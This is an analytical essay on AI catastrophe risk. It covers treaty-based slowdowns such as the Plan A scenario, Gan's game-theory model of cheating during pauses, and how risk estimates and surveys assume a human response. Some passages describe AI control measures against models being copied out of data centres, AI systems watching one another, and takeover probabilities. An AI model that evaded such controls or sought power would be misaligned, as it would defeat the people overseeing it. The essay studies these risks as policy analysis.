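Suppose AI carries a 2% risk of catastrophe every year for 50 years. The chance of getting through all 50 is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36%, so the total risk is 64%. If a treaty halves the annual risk for the first ten years and then lapses, the total falls only to 60%. If the treaty lasts all 50 years, the total falls to 39%. (All these numbers are invented.)

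After ten years, the shorter treaty would look like a success because it would have cut that decade's risk from 18% to 10%. But it does little to reduce the total risk over five decades, because it leaves the risk in the other four unchanged.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar point about extinction in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). In his simplest model, every century carries the same risk, and eliminating all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one extra century of civilisation, however high the risk is. This is because later centuries are still dangerous, so humanity probably won't last long enough to benefit much more. Reducing risk now is worth far more if the danger later falls to a very low level and stays there, but Thorstad doubts that it will.

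Supporters of a delay reply that it can make the later years safer if people use the time to solve the problem. If ten years of research under the treaty cut the annual risk to 0.5% for the remaining 40 years, the total would be 26%, which is lower than if the risk were halved for all 50 years. If people learned nothing, even a perfect ten-year halt would only postpone the danger, because fifty years at 2% would still follow and the total would still be 64%.

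### A slowdown with an end date

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is a long scenario about how to use such a delay. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Plan A is a verified slowdown agreement, the fourth of the five levels of intervention.

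The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to be worthwhile for each of them even if the other cheats as much as it can. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains how this would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design AI chips and few factories make them, so the governments could order them to supply only licensed customers, with inspectors from both countries watching. Most existing chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the others. The forecasters estimate that the governments would find 98.5% of all chips this way. These would go into licensed data centres where each country's auditors could see what the other was doing. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but the forecasters think it would take only a year or two to develop.

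According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, all new training would stop while the two countries negotiated, then resume under a ceiling on capability that both would raise at the same time and rate. Companies would have to publish their algorithms, but not their finished models. This requirement would make it less profitable to search for better algorithms, so most progress would come from extra chips, which inspectors can count.

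Both countries would pause again in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts. The plan relies mainly on control, in case these systems are not aligned. The data centres would have such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Inside the data centres, the expert-level systems would work on alignment until about 2040. Even this "slow" path would transform society. Rodriguez and Cox note in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

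Plan A also aims to make the build-up of chips reversible. China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its own in Mongolia, so that each country's chips were within easy reach of its rival's army. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own chips to keep the rival from seizing them. Plan A's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction". One critic, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, can't imagine Canadian voters agreeing to host data centres that were put there because Canada is easy to attack. The scheme also requires governments to destroy some of their most valuable property in the middle of a crisis, and a government that thought it could defend its data centres, or move some of the chips in time, would have good reason to refuse.

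Alexander gives three main reasons why the slowdown needs a time limit:

- Treaties collapse. If the deal fails before anyone has solved alignment, the race starts again.
- Some chips will stay hidden. The forecasters calculate that if China hid 1.5% of its chips, a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, but it would get there eventually.
- Training becomes cheaper. Once a university-sized computer is enough to train dangerous AI, nobody can be sure that a rival has none.

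He adds that the risk from AI falls as alignment research continues, but the chance of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that AI could have prevented rises. He concludes that people should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

This deadline is for building AI that people can trust, not superintelligence. In the scenario, governments in about 2040 give aligned AI the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. Alexander thinks most of the reasons to hurry disappear at that point, so if the aligned systems chose to take until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, people should let them.

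### How long arms-control treaties last

The precedents for treaty collapse come mostly from nuclear weapons. START, which limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, and its successor New START together lasted about three decades. Disputes over Ukraine strained New START in 2023, and it expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026) records that President Trump declined a Russian proposal to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, by Alexander's count, before the United States withdrew. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the withdrawal undermined a deal whose effectiveness people had already questioned.

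Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026) finds that the US and Russia have ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of arms-control treaties over the past 20 years. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and finds that nearly 40% had no oversight. Others let members raise concerns or report on themselves, and only the strictest gave an independent body the right to check compliance. States made 17 of these strictest agreements in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

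Wan and colleagues think strong verification requires some mutual trust at a time when both sides are very vulnerable. The most durable verification systems arose when rivals could lose everything from undetected cheating and had no other way to discover it. Two governments that feared superintelligence might be in that position, but they might leave it if the fear faded or if one decided it could win.

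It would be a mistake to read an annual chance of collapse off this history, since AI differs from warheads in many ways. But the chance matters a great deal, as two invented rates show:

| Chance of collapse each year | Deal survives 10 years | Deal survives 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% |

Suppose a plan that uses expert-level AI needs 10 years, while a plan that keeps AI weak needs 30 but is sure to solve alignment if it lasts that long. Suppose also that a collapse before the work is done means catastrophe. With a 2% annual chance of collapse, the faster plan is better only if its chance of solving alignment in the 10 years is above 67%. With a 5% annual chance, that threshold falls to 36%.

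### Plan A against Plan S

Plan A calls the slower option Plan S, short for "shut it all down", and is sympathetic to it. Plan A most favors versions that treat the deal as temporary and use a halt of several years to plan a safe way to resume. It says people should prefer Plan S if they expect the deal to be stable and doubt that more capable AI would help with safety. Plan A guesses that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so.

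A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed a way to make such a collapse less dangerous. Governments would destroy many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines used in those factories, and would disperse the engineers. If the treaty then failed, a race would take 10 to 20 years to restart, and states could use that time to revive the treaty. This would undermine the assumption in the example above that a collapse means catastrophe, so Plan S would look much better.

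One of Plan A's authors replied that the proposal might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it makes hidden chips more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips, which is minor when everyone else has millions, could be years ahead of everyone in a world without advanced chips. The commenter put the chance that spies would discover such a project at over 70%, and expected states that had blown up their own factories to bomb it. Chips also tend to break after about five years of use, and the project would have trouble replacing them.

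The two sides also disagree about what governments can control. The same commenter doubted that Plan A could slow research on algorithms by more than a factor of two. In his example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method. American regulators notice that the company's model seems smarter, but by the time they have spoken to their Indian counterparts, companies elsewhere have copied the method. Months later, tests suggest that the method makes models more deceptive, and world leaders must decide whether to threaten war over a slightly worse test result. He argued that governments are better at controlling physical objects such as chips and factories.

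Another critic wanted to ban researchers from sharing discoveries and to station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. A supporter of Plan A objected that if researchers found a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it, and each could use it in secret on a small number of chips. The deal would then survive only if both were too frightened to try.

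People who want a longer halt also have to say what humanity would do with the time. One suggestion is to make people more intelligent, through genetic engineering or other means, before they attempt alignment. A Plan A author answered that substantially raising the whole population's intelligence would take at least 40 years, even if everything went very quickly, and that smarter people might just build superintelligence faster. His critic thought smarter people would be better at seeing the danger and finding ways to delay. He also thinks alignment may be vastly harder than Plan A assumes, which would make even a 40-year wait worthwhile.

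Nate Soares of MIRI expects Plan A, as written, to fail. In comments Mowshowitz quotes, he predicts that people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on a wrong answer and proceed anyway. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. He doesn't consider an attempt at Plan A completely fatal, because he could imagine humanity surviving if it were competent and lucky enough to heed such warning signs.

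### Gan's model of a pause

Neither side in this dispute says much about how a pause would affect the incentive to cheat from month to month. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models this for a leading country and a follower. He stresses that his numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Several come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and he chose others himself. His definition of catastrophe includes any catastrophic failure or loss of control, so it is broader than extinction or the permanent loss of human control.

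The model has five parts:

1. Computing power doubles every six months. Developers divide it between customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, capability research gets half and safety gets 5%.
2. Capability runs from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. Better AI speeds up research, so the second half of the scale takes only about three of them.
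3. Danger has two sources. State hazard is the monthly danger of having AI of a given capability in use. Step hazard is the danger of training something stronger whose properties nobody knows yet, so it depends on how fast capability is rising.
4. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards. A year of safety research at the normal rate multiplies the danger at every later level of capability by about 0.36.
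5. The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader.

In symbols, with F for capability, S for safety knowledge, h for state hazard and k for step hazard per unit of capability, the monthly hazard is:

(h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Gan sets the scale so that the leader's AI has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe over the 18 months if it advances at full speed. A pause immediately removes the step hazard. The state hazard continues but shrinks as safety knowledge grows.

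Gan takes two figures from the AI Futures Project, a six-month lead and an assumption that the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. For both to be true, 81% of the follower's initial progress must come from learning from the leader. This diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows, and the follower has to do more of the work itself.

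He gives a formula for a simpler case in which the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed. If diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap each month, and u is the follower's initial progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, then:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

A follower that learned nothing from the leader would catch up in about six months. Better security at the leading companies could therefore lengthen a safe pause. In Gan's full model, halving diffusion from leader to follower increases the catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15.

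The model supports the claim that a delay is worth much more if people use it. With both countries racing, the global risk is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its capability research into safety, the risk falls to 29%. If it pauses for 12 months and gives all its computing power to customers, the risk is still 71%. (Both figures assume that the danger ends when one country reaches the top of the scale.)

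A leader can also be too cautious. In companion work, Gan finds that without a foreign rival, a country's companies would do best to agree to use only 0.06% of their computing power for capability research, which would bring the domestic risk down to 6%. If a foreign rival were racing, companies using that little would fall behind after about 14 months. They would have to use at least 0.85% to stay ahead until they finished.

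### Why the incentive to cheat grows

If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, so the pause can last longer. In Gan's model, a mutual pause of 24 months lowers the global risk to 7%, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3%, again assuming that the danger ends when one country finishes. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that breaks the agreement later can catch up with the leader faster. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The leader therefore has less time to discover a breach and respond, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

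Gan treats the agreement as a game in which each government receives one of four payoffs:

| Outcome for a government | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, both governments advance, because each does better by advancing whatever the other does. With monitoring, a government that cheats receives 3.2 if it isn't caught in time, but ends up in a race and receives 1.0 if it is. If the chance of being caught is 32%, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. Inspectors can therefore deter a government that compares payoffs this way without catching most cheats. But they would need to catch far more than 32% to be reassuring, because at that rate a government that cheated anyway would succeed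 68% of the time.

As the response time shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster, which costs more. Neither government will accept monitoring costs above the 1.5 points it gains by pausing instead of racing. At Gan's assumed costs, monitoring costs exceed that gain once the response time falls below 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause. Until then cooperation is "supportable", meaning neither country would do better by cheating or refusing to join.

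| Assumption | Last month when cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Responding takes two months after detection | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

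Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so each country has more to lose by breaking it. The 31.8 months for cheap monitoring is a limit of the model, because a country that started cheating later could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended.

These dates are sensitive to assumptions that nobody has measured. The game's payoffs are based on a 40% risk of catastrophe from a race, but the rest of the model uses 80%. When Gan uses the higher figure, the countries can sustain cooperation only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, a race is so dangerous that a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race. Its threat to respond therefore isn't credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter a breach. If the leader's risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the countries gain so little from pausing that they would stop cooperating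 almost immediately.

The game also assumes that overtaking the leader during the pause is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader, but the leader resumes and still reaches the top of the scale first. Even when cooperation can be sustained, both countries might race because each expects the other to.

Plan A's pause at expert level would last five years, far longer than 18.9 months. The comparison is not quite fair, because the cheating country in Gan's model uses its whole national AI programme. Under Plan A, inspectors would be watching 98.5% of the chips, so a secret project would have far fewer to use. But both countries would also be building data centres as fast as they can, and in Gan's model the growth of computing power makes cheating more tempting. If the follower's research capacity stopped growing, its catch-up time would stop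 falling. This is a reason to dismantle the chip factories, although better algorithms would have much the same effect as more chips.

### Rules that help at home and hurt abroad

A government that can't reach an agreement might still regulate its own companies. Gan tests several such rules with the follower racing at full speed and compares them under two assumptions about what happens when one country finishes. Under the first, the danger from both countries' AI ends then, for example because the winner uses its AI to stop the loser's. Under the second, the other country keeps going until it finishes too.

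| Policy | Global risk if the danger ends when one country finishes | Global risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader spends 5% on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader spends 0.85% on capability research and 25% on safety | 67% | 67% |
| Monthly limit on the leader's risk | 97% | 99% |
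| Leader's researchers must use older models | 87% | 97% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

A monthly limit on risk and a rule making researchers use older models both raise the global risk in the first column. They slow the leader most when its AI is already very capable, which gives the follower time to catch up, and the world then has two very dangerous AI programmes running at once. Ignoring the follower, the monthly limit lowers the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the rule on older models lowers it to 68%.

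This reversal depends on the assumption that the first country to finish makes everyone safe. Under that assumption, slowing the leader leaves the follower's AI dangerous for longer. Otherwise, the follower goes through the dangerous period anyway, and the second column shows no clear increase in risk from either rule. In that case, the requirement to use older models lowers the risk slightly.

The ranking of the better policies changes too. A 12-month pause by the leader is the best one-country policy in the first column but achieves very little in the second. The best one there is the slowest policy, with 0.85% for capability research. Its risk is the same in both columns because the two countries finish at about the same time. To choose between these policies, a government would need to know whether the winner could end the danger from its rival's AI, and Gan's model can't show that.

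If both countries will eventually finish, the global risk depends heavily on the follower's safety research. Suppose the leader pauses for 12 months. The risk falls from 94% to 62% if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader normally does, and to 47% if it keeps its slower programme but adopts half of the leader's safety discoveries. A country that publishes its safety research may therefore protect itself, even if its rival never signs an agreement.

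An agreement among many countries can be one-sided in the same way. Wan and colleagues recommend that willing states negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons without waiting for the great powers. They point to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 111 states signed and which has stigmatized the use of these weapons. The United States, Russia and China did not sign it. Such a treaty can still protect civilians, because each cluster bomb that isn't dropped saves lives. A similar treaty on superintelligence would give much less protection without the US and China, where the leading developers are.

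### When a safety measure makes failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) that safety measures could make things worse, rather than merely achieve nothing. In their analogy, a rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will improve her grip and let her climb higher before she falls, so a fall that would have broken a few bones will kill her instead.

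Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. The paper presents this as a puzzle, since the conclusion seems absurd but each premise has some plausibility. It doesn't oppose safety measures in general. A checklist for aircraft maintenance does not make aeroplanes much more dangerous in future, whereas a safeguard that prevents small AI accidents may encourage companies to build stronger AI.

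They discuss three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Against this, they argue that safety, unlike destruction, needs near-perfect precision. In darts, for example, hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye may be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. They also repeat the objections to oversight in *AI Survival Stories*, such as that every safeguard is fallible.

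"Mitigators" accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage. Their reply to the second premise resembles the response and resilience layers of defence in depth. "Holists" look beyond the first failure and might say that the benefits of AI outweigh the harm, or that people will learn from a serious accident and prevent later ones.

The first premise is easier to accept than the one the argument requires. In that premise, a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Someone could be sure that AI will eventually cause an accident on that scale and still think extinction unlikely. Safety measures would be useless against catastrophe only if catastrophe itself were certain, which is much harder to defend.

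The argument also depends on what people do after a small accident. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without a certain safeguard, AI kills 10,000 people in an early accident. Half the time this frightens governments into a lasting halt, and half the time development resumes and ends in catastrophe, so the risk of catastrophe is 50%. The safeguard prevents the accident, so it increases the risk only if the chance of catastrophe with it is above 50%. If accidents lead to a halt only one time in ten, the safeguard increases the risk only if that chance is above 90%. The argument is therefore strongest for people who think both that safety work is hopeless and that a disaster would make governments halt development.

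The argument also doesn't apply equally to every measure. A technical fix is like the climber's chalk, which helps her go higher, if it makes a company confident enough to release a stronger model. A ceiling on capability or a coordinated halt keeps the climber where she is, so the third premise is false while either lasts.

Plan A could still fail if it doesn't last. Tom Davidson, another critic whom Mowshowitz mentions, calls its new data centres "dry tinder" because they would let a race go much faster if the deal collapsed. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, acknowledges this danger. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that he thinks the data centres are worth building only if growing quickly has large benefits, inspectors can verify what happens inside them, and governments would reliably destroy the chips if the deal broke down.

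## What do published estimates assume about the human response?

Anyone who estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe has to guess what people will do to prevent it and how well that will work, but few forecasters say what they guessed. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is an exception. In 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 percentage points from AI systems that humans build and the rest from later systems that AI builds. In an online discussion he then gave rough figures for worlds in which nobody tries to prevent a takeover.

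| What Christiano assumes | Probability of takeover |
|---|---|
| People make realistic efforts to avoid it | 15% |
| Nobody makes any effort | 50% |
| Nobody makes any effort, and this continues indefinitely | 80% to 90% |

The first two figures count only AI systems that humans build, and the last assumes that nothing else goes wrong first.

Christiano therefore expects human effort to remove 35 percentage points, or 70% of the risk. Quoting his 15% next to MIRI's view that extinction is the default outcome exaggerates their disagreement, because MIRI assumes that governments don't step in. They still disagree, since Christiano thinks companies might avoid a takeover just by trying to make a good product, and he had little sympathy for people who were confident either way about how hard the problem would be.

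He also doubted that "no effort" describes a coherent world. If a company corrects a deceptive model because customers complain, it is hard to say whether that counts as an effort to avoid takeover. His own hypothetical included armies and police forces that use AI to enforce existing laws, and excluded only new laws against AI. He considered it a serious problem that nobody could say exactly what the 50% was conditional on.

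Christiano was answering someone who had given 95%, and he took the gap between 50% and 95% as a real disagreement. The other person then explained that they had assumed people would try to intervene, but that whatever they tried would be insufficient given how hard the problem turned out to be. Under this meaning of "effective intervention", the loosest one, catastrophe follows almost by definition, and the remaining 5% is roughly the chance of a lucky escape. The two did disagree about AI, but the 95% doesn't measure that disagreement. Christiano's correspondent was fairly confident that a small team would eventually be able to build superintelligence in secret, and that only draconian measures could prevent this.

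Christiano has since become more worried about the near future. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The remark includes no number or stated condition, so it can't be compared with the 15% or the 50%.

### Estimates that already include a response

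The philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential risk" for extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the existential risk from all causes at one in six over the next century, and the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten. He assumed that humanity would recognise these dangers and take significant steps against them. If people carried on as usual, he thought the total would roughly double, to one in three.

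We can roughly infer from these two totals how likely he thought a good response was. If a good response removed the danger completely, he would be giving it a 50% chance, because one in six is halfway between zero and one in three. If it left a 5% risk, the chance would be about 59%. He doubled only the total, so the one in ten for AI would not necessarily double too. Better preparation might reduce the risk from pandemics more than the risk from misaligned AI, or the reverse.

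Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks the risk into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes and carries out plans | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
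| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, such as $1 trillion | 65% |
| This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10% in 2022.

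The fourth and fifth premises cover most of the human response. Under the fourth, a misaligned system does no damage if tests expose it or managers refuse to deploy it. The fifth starts from damage on a scale that would usually be a very clear warning. The 60% chance that the damage stops there includes the chance that people notice and correct the problem, as well as the chance that the systems are too weak to go further. The second premise also leaves some room for policy, since a government could make dangerous AI less profitable.

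If Carlsmith's fifth premise were set to 100%, the product would be about 13%, and if the fourth were too, it would be about 20%. These figures show how much the two premises lower the total, though they are not his estimates for a world without any effort. Someone who starts from his 5% and lowers it because governments would surely react to a disaster counts that reaction twice.

Nate Soares of MIRI, who reviewed the report and put his own estimate above 77%, objected to multiplying the probabilities of so many stages. The product tends to shrink as an author lists more stages, even if every stage is likely. Six stages at 80% each give 26%, while six at 95% give 74%, and many people hesitate to write 95% even when they have good reason to.

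Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one takes the earlier stages as given, which is hard to do. Suppose AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. In that world, developers deployed dangerous systems despite whatever tests and rules existed, so its institutions are probably worse than average at correcting mistakes. Someone who estimates the fifth premise's probability by picturing today's governments will give a figure that is too low. Soares's objection shows that the human response is one of the easiest things to get wrong. It doesn't show that the overall 5% estimate is wrong, since someone could take all this into account and still choose 40% for the fifth premise.

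### What surveys ask AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading conferences or journals. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in these venues.

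AI Impacts has hardly changed its question about extinction between survey rounds. In 2023, it asked researchers for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes almost all of that year's questions as identical to those of earlier rounds. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the latest round, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question from the latest round, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

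The question doesn't mention policy. A literal answer would be an overall estimate that accounts for possible changes in policy, but some respondents may have assumed that companies and governments carry on as they do now. Even respondents who read the question literally can give the same answer while holding very different views. One researcher might believe that AI carries a 40% risk without strong measures, and see a three in four chance of measures that remove the danger entirely. Another might expect no such measures and still put the risk at 10%. Both would answer 10%, but only the first would raise their estimate, to 40%, on learning that the measures weren't coming.

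The researchers also disagreed about which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't prove that opinion has changed. If it has, a slowdown may be more likely than researchers thought in December 2024, and their estimates of catastrophe may assume too low a chance of one.

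Kestin and Soares tried to have all respondents assume the same human response. In March 2026, they surveyed the audience at a Harvard event where Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They used the AI Impacts question but told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

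Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the added clause may have pushed the answers up. But people who choose to attend a talk about extinction are likely to be more worried than most, and the audience answered more than two years after the researchers in the 2023 survey. Measuring the clause's effect would require giving it to a random half of the same group.

Even an explicit assumption about the human response can be interpreted in different ways. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge risks first under business as usual and then with "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to address them. The average probability that misalignment would cause a catastrophe by 2030 fell from about 17% in the first case to 9% in the second. A catastrophe here could be a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far less than extinction.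 The researchers kept the description of these efforts short to avoid anchoring experts on figures that meant little to them, and they admit that different experts may have pictured different policies.

### When the scenario fixes AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, fixes something else. From May to June 2026 it asked a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios:

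| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress up to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress up to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Neither scenario includes a stated assumption about policy. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before 10% of humanity died, so their answers assume a human response. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, UK or EU would block the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds.

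Fixing the speed of AI progress still rules out some policies. If AI matches the best humans by 2030, governments can't have imposed an effective halt well before then. The rapid scenario excludes the strongest early measures, though it allows for later ones. The slow scenario includes both worlds where governments deliberately slowed AI down and worlds where the technology proved difficult. Many experts may have had technical obstacles in mind, so the fivefold gap between 2% and 10% isn't a reliable measure of the benefit of a slowdown agreement.

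The outcome differs from the one in the AI Impacts survey too. A takeover that killed few people wouldn't count, but a war or pandemic caused by AI might, even if humans remained in control afterwards. The institute had asked about AI disasters of the same size in a 2022 tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, according to Hadshar. The median probability of such a disaster by 2100 was about 12% among the experts and 2% among the superforecasters. For extinction from AI, the medians were about 3% and 0.4%. The tournament forecasts didn't assume any particular speed of AI progress, so the 12% isn't directly comparable with the 10% for rapid progress.

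### A survey of agreement

Other surveys measure opinion without asking people for their probability of an AI catastrophe, known in slang as "P(doom)". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements. He didn't tell them what policies to assume.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
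| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

"AGI", or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

The first two percentages add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently agree with both if they think catastrophe is unlikely because researchers are concerned about it and will deal with it. The statement about turning AI off is directly about the human response. Among experts who knew at least a fair amount about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed with the statement, compared with 41% of the rest.

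Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, but people may instead read about safety because they already worry about AI. His sample is small, about 10% of those he emailed answered, and most of the ten or so safety researchers came from the fellowship where he ran the study. The survey is better evidence of disagreement among experts over whether humans could stop a misbehaving AI than of how many experts hold each view.

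### Working back to the risk without coordination

A government considering a treaty needs to know the risk without one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies devices that would be built into AI chips and let countries verify how their rivals use the chips. Aarne and Petrie note that survey estimates of overall risk already include the chance that countries coordinate, so the risk without coordination should be higher.

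How much higher depends on two more numbers. If c is the chance of coordination and r is the risk that remains with it, then:

risk without coordination = (overall risk − c × r) ÷ (1 − c)

Suppose a respondent's overall estimate is 10% and she thinks coordination would leave a 2% risk. If she sees a 30% chance of coordination, her risk without it is about 13%. If she sees a 60% chance, it is 22%. The correction is therefore larger for people who thought governments were more likely to cooperate. None of the surveys above asked for both the chance of coordination and the risk that would remain with it, so nobody can work out the corrected figure for AI researchers as a group.

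### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can also change the response it depends on. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused his former employers of risking human extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), an essay by a mathematician sceptical of such predictions, reports that Coxon's posts drew more than 170 million views within days. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development of frontier models, and politicians began to discuss federal oversight. If measures like these prevented a catastrophe, people might cite its absence as proof that Coxon was wrong.

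A conditional warning, such as "there is a 60% chance of catastrophe if nobody acts", makes no prediction about a world in which people act, so it would not be wrong if they acted and no catastrophe followed. An overall estimate is harder to judge, because some of the response it allows for may be a reaction to the estimate itself.

Suppose the risk is 60% if governments do nothing and 10% if they act. Suppose also that they take their cue from one respected forecaster, so that the chance they act equals whatever probability of catastrophe she publishes. (These numbers are invented.)

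| Published forecast | Chance that governments act | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 55% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% | 30% |

A forecast of 40% is the only one that would be correct after she published it. If she ignored her forecast's effect and published 60%, she would overstate the risk by 30 percentage points, but she would make the world much safer than if she had published 10%.

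There is always a forecast that will still be accurate after people respond to it if their response changes smoothly with the published number, as Herbert Simon showed for election predictions in 1954. If the response is abrupt, there may be no such forecast. For example, if governments were certain to act on any forecast of 50% or more and to ignore any lower one, no forecast would be accurate, because publishing 50% or more would cut the risk to 10% and publishing a lower number would leave it at 60%.

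The table also shows how a reassuring forecast can do harm. Christiano's estimate is only 15% because he expects people to make an effort to reduce the risk. If a minister cut that effort because the estimate seemed low, the risk would rise towards 50%.

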